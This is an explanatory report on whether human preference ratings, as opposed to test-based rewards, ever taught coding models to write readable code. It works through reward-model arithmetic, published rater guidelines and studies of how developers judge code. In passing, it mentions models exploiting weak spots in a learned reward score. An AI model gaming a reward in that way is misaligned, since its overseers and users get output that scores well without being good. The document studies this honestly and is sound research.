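# Whether human preference ratings ever gave coding models a readability signal

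## How would a rating teach a model to write readable code?

Coding models are language models that write computer programs. They first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of one, across a very large body of text and code. At that stage, a model can continue a file but has no particular habit of answering requests. Developers give it that habit in a second phase, called post-training. For some years, post-training for code relied on people to write example answers for the model to copy and to judge which of two answers was better. Automated tests now supply most of the reward. Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) report in *Themis* that developers who train models to write code mostly avoid learned scoring models and run the code instead, which limits training to functional correctness, or whether the program does the right thing.

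That is a narrow standard. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and concluded that a passed test says little about whether the code is readable, efficient or secure. Kadam cites SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which AI agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. (Correctness and quality are not enemies, though: across the thirteen current models that Kadam tested, maintainability rose with capability.)

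A person who reads a program can notice things that no test measures, such as whether the next programmer will be able to follow it. Older training methods that relied on human ratings may have taught models to write readable code, as people often conclude, but raters' ability to notice readability isn't enough to show that they did. What a rater notices has to pass through several steps before it changes what a model writes, and most laboratories have never published the guidelines their raters worked from.

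### Imitation, preference pairs and the reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented early method for training a model on human ratings. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. Writing code was a small part of the training, but the method is the same for code.

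The process started with imitation training, also called supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. For each token of an example answer, training raises the probability that the model assigns to that token, given everything before it. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is the same next-token objective as in pretraining, applied to different text. The procedure doesn't mark any answer as better than another, so a model becomes more likely to write tidy or messy programs depending on which kind it trains on.

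That mark comes from comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters (also called annotators or labellers) between four and nine answers to one prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, each recording that one answer beat another, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs. Other developers show two answers side by side with a scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that developers commonly reduce this scale to a plain choice before training, so strong and faint preferences are recorded the same way. "Chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the one it was compared with, and both may be poor.

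The pairs then train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between numbers and choices is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding a hundred to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because only the gap matters. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

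The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the imitation-trained model, because optimizing too hard for a learned score produces answers that score well without being good. The whole sequence, from pairs to reward model to reinforcement learning, is called preference training. Its effect can be large. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

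### Rewards from tests

Training with a test-based reward still uses reinforcement learning, but without a reward model. The developer runs the program on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares the two usual ways of scoring the result. A binary reward is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise, while a pass-rate reward is the share of tests passed. The choice affects how well a model learns to write correct code, but two programs that both pass every test get the same full reward under either method.

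### Two programs, one behaviour

Suppose the prompt asks for a function that computes a delivery fee. Standard delivery costs 5, but members and orders of 50 or more pay nothing for it. Express delivery adds 10 for everybody. Here is program A:

```python
STANDARD_FEE = 5
EXPRESS_SURCHARGE = 10
FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM = 50

def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    return base_fee(total, member) + express_fee(express)

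def base_fee(total, member):
    if member or total >= FREE_DELIVERY_MINIMUM:
        return 0
    return STANDARD_FEE

def express_fee(express):
    return EXPRESS_SURCHARGE if express else 0
```

And program B:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    if member:
        if express:
            return 10
        else:
            return 0
    else:
        if total >= 50:
            if express:
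                return 10
            else:
                return 0
        else:
            if express:
                return 15
            else:
                return 5
```

Programs A and B return the same fee for every order, but they differ in readability, which is how easily a programmer can understand code by reading it. Program A gives each pricing rule its own name and place. In program B, the reader has to reconstruct the rules from six return statements behind five conditions. Developers' own readability ratings are related to similar features. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024), the ratings correlated most strongly with naming, code length, how understandable the code's goal was, and reading flow. Layout is arguably separate. *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility* (2021) proposes calling it legibility and keeping "readability" for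 what programming constructs, idioms and meaningful names contribute.

None of this makes A more readable by definition. Someone who only wants to know what a non-member pays for express delivery on an order of 30 can follow B to a single number, but with A they have to read two helper functions and do an addition. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that there is no single objective criterion for readability, and instead uses a mixture of signs such as adherence to coding standards, the number of branches, and how the code looks to people.

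Maintainability, which includes readability, is how easily and safely code can be changed later. The international standard for software quality, ISO/IEC 25010, refers to modification by the intended maintainers, as reproduced by arc42, a project that publishes guides for software architects. Maintainability also includes qualities such as modularity, the degree to which a change to one component leaves the rest unaffected.

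If the shop raises its express surcharge from 10 to 12, the programmer edits one line in A. In B the surcharge appears in three places, once as part of the number 15. A programmer who only replaces each "10" in B will leave some customers paying the old price.

### What each reward makes of the pair

Eight tests can cover every combination of member or not, express or not, and order above or below 50. Both programs pass all eight, so each gets a binary reward of 1 and a pass rate of 8/8. More tests would not distinguish them, because the programs return the same output for every input.

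The tie between A and B persists in training. Widely used algorithms such as GRPO draw several answers to one prompt and strengthen those that score above the group's average. If every answer passes, they all score exactly the average and, as Lambert notes, there is nothing to learn from the difference between them. If five out of eight answers pass, including A and B, the average reward is 0.625, so A and B each score 0.375 above it and training strengthens them equally.

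With raters the sum comes out differently. Show the bare programs to 100 raters and let 60 choose A, a figure picked purely for illustration. Write d for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss of the reward model on these verdicts is

−0.6 ln σ(d) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(d))

The slope of the loss is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 60% majority for the cleaner program therefore becomes a consistent reward bonus of about 0.41 for that program.

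The effect of a 0.41 bonus on what the model writes depends on β, the strength of the penalty for drifting. At the ideal end point of training, which Lambert sets out, the original odds of writing A rather than B are multiplied by e^(d/β), where d is the bonus. Suppose the imitation-trained model writes B nine times for every A. With β = 1, the odds of A grow by a factor of 1.5, and its share of the two rises from 10% to about 14%. With β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 58, and A's share rises to about 87%. Real training runs may stop well short of that end point. Still, the arithmetic supports the popular assumption more than one might expect, since a preference far from unanimous can reshape a model's habits if it is consistently for the same kind of code. Under the test-based reward, d is 0, so the odds stay at nine to one in favor of B.

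### What has to hold

A readability signal is a consistent tendency of a training reward to favour the more readable of two equally correct programs. The programs must be equally correct because a reward based on tests might encourage clean code indirectly, if models that write cleanly also make fewer mistakes, but it would still be rewarding correctness. The tendency must be consistent because a reward that favours the more readable program on one task and the less readable one on the next teaches the model nothing about readability.

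For ratings to produce such a signal, five things have to be true, and the failure of any one is enough to lose it.

1. Raters look at the code's structure. Someone who reads the explanation around a program, or runs it and checks the output, has learned nothing that separates A from B. The overall vote conceals how many people looked. If one rater in three studies the structure and four in five of those choose A, while everybody else tosses a coin, the result is 60% for A, exactly as if all 100 had read both programs closely and divided 60 to 40.

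2. Raters agree about it. An even split gives a gap of ln 1, which is zero, however carefully each rater read. A split of 60 to 40 is already close to that: two raters drawn at random would give the same verdict only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). For comparison, the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another about 73% of the time over a broad mix of mostly non-coding tasks.

3. Presentation does not drown it. Presentation is everything in an answer except the working code: explanation, tone, length, formatting and comments. Raters judge whole answers, and as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* puts it, the resulting preferences are multidimensional but "squashed into one number". Imagine that the better-presented answer earns a bonus of 1, and that good presentation falls to A or B by chance. Then A finishes either 1.41 ahead or 0.59 behind, and the reward picks the more readable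 program half the time, no more often than a coin would.

4. The reward model learns it. In a real dataset the 100 verdicts would mostly concern different pairs of programs, so the reward model has to find what the winners have in common. Program A has clearer structure than B, but it is also shorter, has more functions and contains more capital letters. A reward model that had latched on to any of these would predict the raters' choice on this pair just as well, and would go wrong on the first short program that nobody can follow.

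5. Training acts on it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model sometimes writes; if nothing like A ever turns up among its answers, a bonus for A goes unpaid. A heavy drift penalty can hold the model near its old habits, as the case of β = 1 showed. And the score may have weak spots that are easier to exploit than clean structure is to produce.

Most of this list does not apply to imitation training, which involves no verdict and no reward. The model learns to write readable code if the example answers contain it, whether or not anyone chose them for their readability, and it learns nested conditions just as well if the examples contain those.

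## What were raters of code asked to judge?

InstructGPT's raters saw very little code, so they had few chances to favour readable code. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort the reward model's prompts by purpose into ten categories, none of them specifically for code. The largest were text generation (45.6%), open questions (12.4%) and brainstorming (11.2%), and the other seven included chat and summarization. Some prompts may still have asked for code, since contractors could have filed a request for a function under "generation" or "other". But Ouyang and colleagues describe code and languages other than English together as a "tiny minority" of their training data.

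Models might still have learned to write readable code indirectly, from ratings that favored clear prose. InstructGPT answered questions about code more reliably than the original GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to follow instructions in general, including on subjects its raters hardly touched. They did not test whether a preference for clear prose carries over to code in the same way, and their evidence for the broader suggestion is informal. They kept no figures, and the one example about code that they print is an answer they call not quite correct.

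Later open datasets did not immediately add ratings of code. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes human ratings under the name HelpSteer so that others can train reward models on them. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released 7,118 preference pairs, none of them on a coding prompt. Yet in October 2024 a reward model trained on this data came top of RewardBench, a public comparison of more than 140 reward models that partly tests whether they can tell correct from incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. A reward model can therefore score code with some success even if no rater in its preference data judged any, so a model's coding habits may not come from what raters thought of code.

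NVIDIA's next release included code, and it is the main documented case of people rating code for preference training. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples, of which 8,857 (22%) are about code. It also confirms that the earlier set excluded code.

Each sample is a conversation that ends in two answers from different models. The coding prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share, and date from April 2023 or earlier. Python accounts for 38% of the code samples, and JavaScript, HTML and CSS together account for 23%. The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A typical answer, including its explanation, was about 2,100 characters long, roughly six times the length of program A, the tidier of the two delivery-fee programs.

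Raters judged only the last answer, and under the guidelines of Wang and colleagues each conversation was self-contained, so raters could not see any file that had not been pasted in. Conversations could have at most 2,000 words. These limits made maintainability hard to judge, because how safely a programmer can change a function depends a good deal on the code around it. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues note that the InstructGPT contractors could not see where an answer would end up.

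### Who did the rating

It takes a programmer to judge how two programs differ, but Ouyang and colleagues did not select raters for programming skill. They screened candidates on how closely they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, and on how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts. They also considered the topics and cultural groups for which candidates felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Contractors were told to skip any task for which they lacked the expertise. This rule keeps uninformed ratings of code out of the data, but it also makes code even rarer there.

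NVIDIA recruited raters specifically for code through Scale AI, a company that hires and manages people to label data. These raters had work experience in software engineering, and three to five of them judged each sample independently. According to Wang and colleagues, about a quarter of the code raters were in the United States, a fifth in India and 15% in Egypt. Raters working on the general and scientific samples had to flag and skip any task with non-trivial code in the request or in one of the answers. All raters could search the web, but NVIDIA barred them from using language models.

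Google appears to have moved the other way. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (2024) relays a TechCrunch report on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluated Gemini's answers. The older guidance let contractors skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding. The new guidance told them not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand", and to note what they didn't know.

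Someone who can't program can judge mostly the presentation of a coding answer, such as whether the explanation sounds sensible and the layout looks tidy. Google told Engadget that its raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If so, the episode is evidence of how one large developer evaluated coding answers, but only weak evidence of what any reward model learned.

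### What came first

Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data. The instructions changed during the project, and the excerpt in the paper comes from the final evaluations, when truthfulness and harmlessness took priority. It describes a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, uses clear language and doesn't ramble. In borderline cases, raters had to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. For every answer, they also filled in a form with a quality score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no questions on matters such as invented facts, violent content and moral judgements. Neither the form nor the excerpt mentions code.

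An undated template from Mercor, a data vendor, has a similar order. Mercor supplies specialists who write prompts in their own field and rank the answers. Under its *Example RLHF guidelines*, they rank by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order, and explain any trade-offs. A helpful answer follows the rater's instructions and helps solve the task. A programmer could count readability as part of helpfulness, but program B also solves the task, and the template doesn't require the programmer to look further. Mercor presents the template as an example, so a client who cared about code quality could have added to it.

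NVIDIA's guidelines are far more detailed. Raters first scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales: correctness, clarity, simplicity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Then they compared the two answers and chose one of six verdicts, ranging from "slightly better" to "much better" for either answer. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. Wang and colleagues list the criteria in order of priority. The table shows that order beside a hypothetical sample whose two answers are program A and program B, both without explanation.

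| Priority | Instruction to raters | Programs A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall helpfulness | The ranking should match the difference in overall scores | Open: a rater may mark B down for its structure |
| 2. Correctness and completeness | Prefer the answer that does what the user requested, with the least damaging errors | Tie |
| 3. Coherence and clarity | Prefer answers that are easier to understand, add relevant explanation or have better formatting | A, if the rater applies this to code |
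| 4. Length | Consider only if everything above is tied | A, by three lines |
| 5. Simplicity of language | Consider only if everything above is tied | Tie, since there is no prose |

A rater who values clean structure could reward it in two ways. Overall helpfulness covers any relevant quality that the other scales miss, and an answer made of clear code is arguably easier to understand. Some evidence suggests that raters make fine distinctions of this kind. In the earlier, code-free dataset, Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score. An engineer who gave both delivery-fee programs full marks could therefore still have chosen A for its structure.

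The engineer might not do so, because there is an easier option. Under the guidelines, a rater who considers two answers tied should slightly prefer the shorter one. Suppose three raters see no difference between A and B, but A is three lines shorter. All three will record a slight preference for A, and the training data will look the same as if they had all found A slightly better structured. If A were instead terse and cryptic, the same rule would favor the less readable program.

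The guidelines use the word "readable" mostly for something other than code. Under clarity, Wang and colleagues told raters to prefer answers that are "more readable due to their formatting", such as paragraphs, lists and tables in markdown. They also told raters to ignore typing errors in most cases unless the errors made the answer much harder to read. The simplicity scale covers vocabulary and sentence structure, from language that a child under six could follow to the professional language of lawyers and engineers.

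These rules can favour the worse program. If the answer with program B has a heading, a bulleted list of the pricing rules and a worked example, and the answer with program A has only code, the clarity rule favours B. B's answer may even be better overall, since a customer who only wants to understand the fees would probably learn more from it. But the reward model's training data then includes a vote for the answer with the less readable code.

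Formatting could also affect ratings a lot. Wang and colleagues reserved "much better" for large differences, such as an entirely correct answer against one with a major mistake, or "major differences in readability and formatting". A badly formatted answer could therefore lose by as much as a wrong one. When both answers were correct and one was significantly clearer or better formatted, raters were supposed to choose "better", one step below "much better".

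The guidelines do not mention running code or prescribe any other way to find out whether a program worked. Raters could check facts with a search engine, and correctness had its own scale and a set of checkboxes for errors and omissions. The lack of testing instructions is limited evidence of what code raters were told, because NVIDIA used the same document for poems and physics questions and gave code raters extra instructions whose wording it did not print.

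### Comments and coding style

The extra instructions are the closest thing in the documentation to a request for readable code. According to Wang and colleagues' one-sentence summary, raters of code had to assess whether it had enough comments, "for readability", and whether it followed established coding styles, for which the paper cites Google's published style guides.

NVIDIA's written instructions count in favour of the popular assumption. The company asked experienced engineers to examine the code in nearly nine thousand samples for qualities that no test measures. If the raters followed the instructions, their preferences should lean towards commented and conventionally styled code, some of which will be easier to read.

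However, the request covers less than readability. Good comments are part of the presentation and can help the next programmer a great deal, but commenting each branch of program B would not remove its nested conditions or repeated surcharge. B's names and indentation are also conventional enough to satisfy most style guides. The summary does not mention nesting, duplication or how hard the code would be to change, so a rater could follow both parts of the request exactly and still prefer a well-commented B to an uncommented A.

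It is also unclear how much the request counted. The published order of priorities does not list comments or style separately, so raters had to consider them under helpfulness or clarity, or treat them as secondary. Wang and colleagues later trained a language model to predict the raters' rankings. The short version of the scoring guidelines they gave it covered correctness, clarity, instruction following, relevance and level of detail, but not comments or coding style.

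*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a companion project, asked raters for written feedback on single answers. It encouraged those working on code to say whether there were enough comments and whether the code followed Google's recommended practices. Feedback on code averaged 519 characters, compared with 438 for all feedback. The researchers say this is because coding prompts often required raters to check the implementation, which gave them concrete faults to report. They do not describe how raters checked it.

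Other people then rewrote the answers to follow the feedback. Answers to general prompts grew by an average of 34 characters (2%), while answers about code grew by 782 (35%), from 2,244 to 3,026. Wang and colleagues think the editors probably added comments and explanation, or handled cases the original program had missed, such as making a Unix solution also work on Windows. They don't break down the increase, so it is unclear how much came from comments or whether some editors also restructured the code.

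The conditions of the work made restructuring less likely, though. Wang and colleagues found that some editors ignored the feedback and made the changes they thought were needed. The researchers attributed this to an incentive to avoid problems that would take a long time to fix. Pulling three pricing rules out of a nest of conditions and making sure that every fee is still right takes longer than adding a few comments.

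### The reasons raters gave

NVIDIA's raters also wrote a justification of one or two sentences for every comparison. Wang and colleagues searched these justifications for keywords related to each of the five scales. For each scale, the table gives the percentage of justifications that contain at least one related keyword.

| Keywords about | General | Science and maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
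| Correctness ("accurate", "error", "missing") | 49.4 | 62.4 | 55.1 |
| Coherence ("clear", "structure", "format") | 50.0 | 56.5 | 54.0 |
| Length and detail ("concise", "detailed") | 31.3 | 33.5 | 38.0 |
| Helpfulness ("useful", "instruction") | 17.2 | 17.7 | 19.6 |
| Simplicity ("easy", "basic", "depth") | 8.6 | 10.7 | 12.5 |

Code raters mentioned correctness and coherence about equally often, so they were judging more than whether a program seemed to work. They also mentioned length and simplicity more often than other raters. Wang and colleagues attribute the more frequent mentions of length and detail to the request about comments, and those of simplicity to the request about coding style, which they describe as including readability.

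The differences are small, so they are weak evidence for that interpretation. Raters mentioned length 6.7 percentage points more often for code than for general prompts, and simplicity 3.9 points more often. When code is compared with science and maths, whose raters had no instruction about comments or coding style, the gaps shrink to 4.5 and 1.8 points. Code raters also wrote slightly more, averaging 247 characters against 228 for general prompts and 223 for science and maths, and a longer text is more likely to contain any given word.

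A bigger problem is that the keywords can apply to either a program or the text around it. "Clear", "detailed" and "concise" can all describe an explanation, and "structure" can refer to the order of functions or the order of headings. The list contains neither "readable" nor "comment", and nothing about naming, style or maintenance. Wang and colleagues reused it from their analysis of HelpSteer2-Preference, where raters had no coding tasks to write about. They also warn that the method misses many relevant justifications because it relies on a few very common words. We therefore can't tell from these percentages how often an engineer chose an answer because its code was easier to read.

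### What laboratories have kept private

Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire human specialists to label data, directly or through vendors. Some of them presumably judge code. But for most commercial laboratories, there is no public record of how much code they showed raters, who those raters were, or how important readability was relative to correctness in the raters' instructions.

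Private guidelines may well go further than NVIDIA's. A company that sells a coding assistant has a reason to ask whether its customers will be able to maintain the code, and it could have given its raters pages of advice on structure and naming. The public documents can't rule this out, but anyone who says a particular laboratory's raters rewarded clean code is inferring it unless they have seen the instructions.

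The public record is incomplete even for the documented cases. NVIDIA did not publish the exact wording of its request about comments and style, or any examples Scale AI may have used to train the code raters. Ouyang and colleagues published an excerpt from the evaluation instructions, but the preferences used to train InstructGPT were collected under earlier versions with different priorities. The new wording for Gemini's raters is public only because TechCrunch saw internal guidance, and Engadget quotes just a few lines of it.

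### A separate score for readability

Researchers can ask about code quality directly. For *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, human experts compared two solutions after the researchers had pointed out how they differed. Two years earlier, *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) presented a dataset meant for training that scored readability and coding style separately, but a language model assigned the scores.

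Weyssow and colleagues' dataset has 10,000 programming instructions, divided equally among five qualities: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 14 and gave each model a principle to follow, chosen from ten for that quality. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo then read the four answers together, scored each from 1 to 5 on that quality alone, and gave a reason for each score. This produced 8,000 answers scored for readability and another 8,000 scored for coding style.

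When readability has its own score, a correct answer can't make up for unreadable code, as it can in a single overall verdict. The score still depends on how the instructions define readability. In their text, Weyssow and colleagues define it broadly, saying that structure, style, and useful comments and documentation should all make the code easy to understand. The instructions for GPT-3.5-Turbo are narrower. They begin with the question of how comments and documentation help a reader understand the code, and two of the four criteria, conciseness and relevance, apply only to comments and documentation. All five levels of the scale also refer to them, from "little to no helpful comments/documentation" at 1 to "clear, concise, and comprehensive" ones at 5. The template doesn't mention names, nesting or the division into functions.

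To check GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgement, two of the researchers rated 20 samples for each quality themselves, this time on a scale from 1 to 10. Weyssow and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For readability, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 0.83 with one researcher and 0.91 with the other, while the larger GPT-4-Turbo reached only 0.48 and 0.43. These figures are generous because ratings up to two points apart, such as 7 and 9, counted as agreement. The researchers also followed the same instructions as the models, so their agreement with GPT-3.5-Turbo suggests that it applied those instructions much as a person would, but is little evidence that the instructions capture readability.

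In one of the printed examples, the task was to write a ternary search, a method for finding an item by repeatedly dividing a range into three, and to illustrate each critical stage. GPT-4's answer got a 5 for readability, and the written reason almost entirely praises its comments. CodeLlama-13B-Instruct, a smaller model from Meta, got a 2, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's reason, as Weyssow and colleagues print it, begins, "The code is clear, but the comments are minimal". On that scale, program A would probably score no better than program B, because neither has any comments.

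## Did raters run the code, read it, or use it?

NVIDIA's published guidelines didn't specify how its engineers should check code, and the method matters for judging readability. The two delivery-fee programs look identical when run, so an engineer would have to read them to see the difference before the shop next changes its prices.

Few studies have recorded how people check code before choosing between two programs, and most of those were about correctness. In these studies, paid developers spent several minutes on each pair and seem to have tested some programs by hand. Visitors to a public voting site watched the programs run, and programmers working in their own editors accepted suggestions within seconds. None of the studies measured how much readability influenced the choice, although several measured competing influences.

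### Developers judging pairs with a known answer

Preference data usually doesn't show whether a rater chose well. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* with CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 pairs of programs, most of which have a right answer. In 660 pairs, one program was a correct solution written by a person and the other was a model's attempt that had failed a test. Another 352 pairs contained two correct programs, one of which needed fewer processor instructions. In another 207, an automatic security checker had found a weakness in one program but not in a repaired version of it.

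Eighteen developers judged the pairs. Two-thirds had a degree in computer science, and 95% had more than two years' programming experience. Three of them judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted. A pair they called equal scored half a point, the average score from guessing.

| | Correctness | Efficiency | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per developer | 6.8 minutes | about 9 minutes | about 9 minutes |
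| Verdicts given with "very high" confidence | 31.8% | 11.3% | 19.2% |
| Pairs left undecided | 18.8% | 10.6% | 73.9% |
| Right when they did decide | 93% | 78% | 87% |
| Accuracy, with half a point for undecided pairs | 84.9% | 74.9% | 59.7% |

Liu and colleagues report most of these figures directly, and the fourth row can be calculated from the others. On security, for example, the undecided pairs contributed 37 of the 59.7 points, so the other 22.7 came from the 26.1% of pairs where the developers chose one.

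The developers preferred the vulnerable program in only about 3% of pairs. Their security score was low because in most of the others they saw no difference, although there was one. A reward model would learn very little about security from these ratings, because an undecided pair is either dropped from the training data or, under a rule like NVIDIA's, counted as a preference for the shorter answer.

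Across all the tasks, each developer spent an average of 7.8 minutes on a pair, so three developers spent 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues put the cost at about $6.10 per pair, even at California's minimum wage. They also removed comments from these pairs so that a confident comment could not make a faulty program look right. They later found that comments could lower the accuracy of preference models.

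Some of the developers apparently ran the programs. They wrote in their notes that correctness can be checked by manual testing, while efficiency and security are harder to judge without specialist knowledge. Liu and colleagues do not report how many developers tested the programs, or how often. But a single well-chosen test would have exposed some of the developers' mistakes that the paper describes. One task asked for a count of certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". In another, the developers could not distinguish between two programs because they had not considered an input of zero.

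In one security example, three developers compared two programs that looked up information about a running process. One passed its request through the operating system's command shell, where an attacker could insert their own command. The other called the lookup tool directly. All three developers preferred the unsafe version. Running both programs on an ordinary request would not have revealed the flaw, since both would have worked.

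CodePrefBench contains no readability test with a known answer. The closest thing is a fourth set of pairs, for which Liu and colleagues asked the developers which program they would use. They started with 309 programming tasks, had one model write eight solutions to each, and picked the two solutions whose text differed most. Only 145 pairs (47%) had preferences that did not conflict. Readability may well have influenced those choices, but correctness, speed or habit could have too, and nobody had established beforehand which program was more readable.

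The security result is only a partial guide to readability. Neither quality shows up when a program runs, but recognising a security weakness takes specialist knowledge, whereas any programmer who tries to follow a confusing function experiences the problem directly. Still, the result shows that experienced developers can spend nine minutes on a pair of programs and record no preference when there is a real difference between them, and that applies to readability too.

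### What ChatGPT's reviewers missed

OpenAI has published similar evidence. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out faults in code. They compared its reviews with those of contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%. Their median time per review was about 50 minutes, more than six times as long as a CodePrefBench developer spent on a pair. Writing a review takes more work than rating an answer, so ordinary ratings probably got less attention. The researchers also reduced each answer to its largest block of code so that the surrounding explanation couldn't sway reviewers.

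For the main test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so the bugs were chosen partly for being hard for models to find. CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT still caught substantially more of them than the human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers made fewer comments, they sometimes did not know the software library involved, and some of the bugs were hard to find. But the reviewers reported far fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints.

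People who could run a program could still miss its bugs, because they had to think of an input that would trigger them. People don't seem to do better when they can't run the code. In a separate experiment, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors two solutions to a competition-style problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to identify the correct solution without running any code. Their accuracy dropped markedly as the problems became harder, and the researchers found some pairs that people struggled to tell apart.

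Raters may have had too little time to judge readability. If 50 minutes are not enough to find the bugs in a short program, a rater who puts correctness first may never consider its structure. A rater could still notice confusing structure while looking for bugs, and might even resent it for making the search harder, but the study did not measure this. Its questions concerned severe problems, missed bugs and false alarms, and contractors who compared reviews were told to favour those that avoided "nitpicks". The published form does not define the word, which could easily cover a complaint about an unclear function name. If it did, the instructions would have discouraged the kind of remark that a readability signal depends on. However, they applied to the training of CriticGPT, not to the ratings that trained ChatGPT.

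The same paper contains a rare check on ratings actually used for training. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without CriticGPT's help, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

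The 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all "flawless" answers were bad. Most of the tasks did not involve code, and a persuasive but mistaken criticism may have misled some reviewers. Still, the exercise uncovered hundreds of errors in answers rated flawless. It also suggests that asking a second person is a poor way to find such errors, because people tend to miss the same things.

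ChatGPT's raters did catch some bugs. For another part of the study, McAleese and colleagues collected programming answers that the original rater had scored low while pointing out a clear fault. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones and easier for people to find. The ratings therefore carried information about correctness, but mostly about the more visible bugs. McAleese and colleagues don't report whether the same raters also marked down code that worked but was hard to follow.

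### Voting after the program has run

Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models, shows voters two written answers side by side, so judging code there involves a lot of reading. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *BigCodeArena* that people cannot reliably tell what a long program will do by looking at it, and they built a version of the site that runs the programs before people vote.

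A visitor to BigCodeArena types a request, such as a photo gallery website. Two models each write a program, and the site extracts the code, installs any software it depends on and runs it in an isolated environment. The site waits for both programs to finish before showing either, so a faster model gains no advantage. The visitor then sees the two results side by side and can click buttons, fill in forms or play a game. The site also shows the source code in collapsible blocks, and the visitor can edit it and run it again. The visitor then votes for one answer, calls a tie or rejects both.

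The researchers collected 14,123 conversations over five months in 2025, from visitors at more than 500 IP addresses and 15 expert volunteers. They kept 4,731 votes after excluding conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code was run. Web design accounted for 36.1% of requests, problem solving for 22.8% and game development for 16.0%.

Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 AI models to predict people's votes from the conversation alone and then with the program's output added, often as a screenshot. Thirteen of the 15 predicted more accurately with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and that of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best predictor, rose from 58.7% to 66.2%. The two exceptions were both versions of InternVL3, the larger of which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would score about 33%. The study did not have people vote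 on the same programs with and without seeing them run, which would have tested directly how the display affects their votes.

The improvement suggests that the votes depended partly on things that are easier to see on the screen than in the source code. The gains were generally largest where appearance mattered most. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gained 16.8 percentage points on diagrams but only 5.9 on problem solving. A person who saw only the source code might have voted differently in some of these cases, although people may not have the same difficulty as models in imagining a web page from its code.

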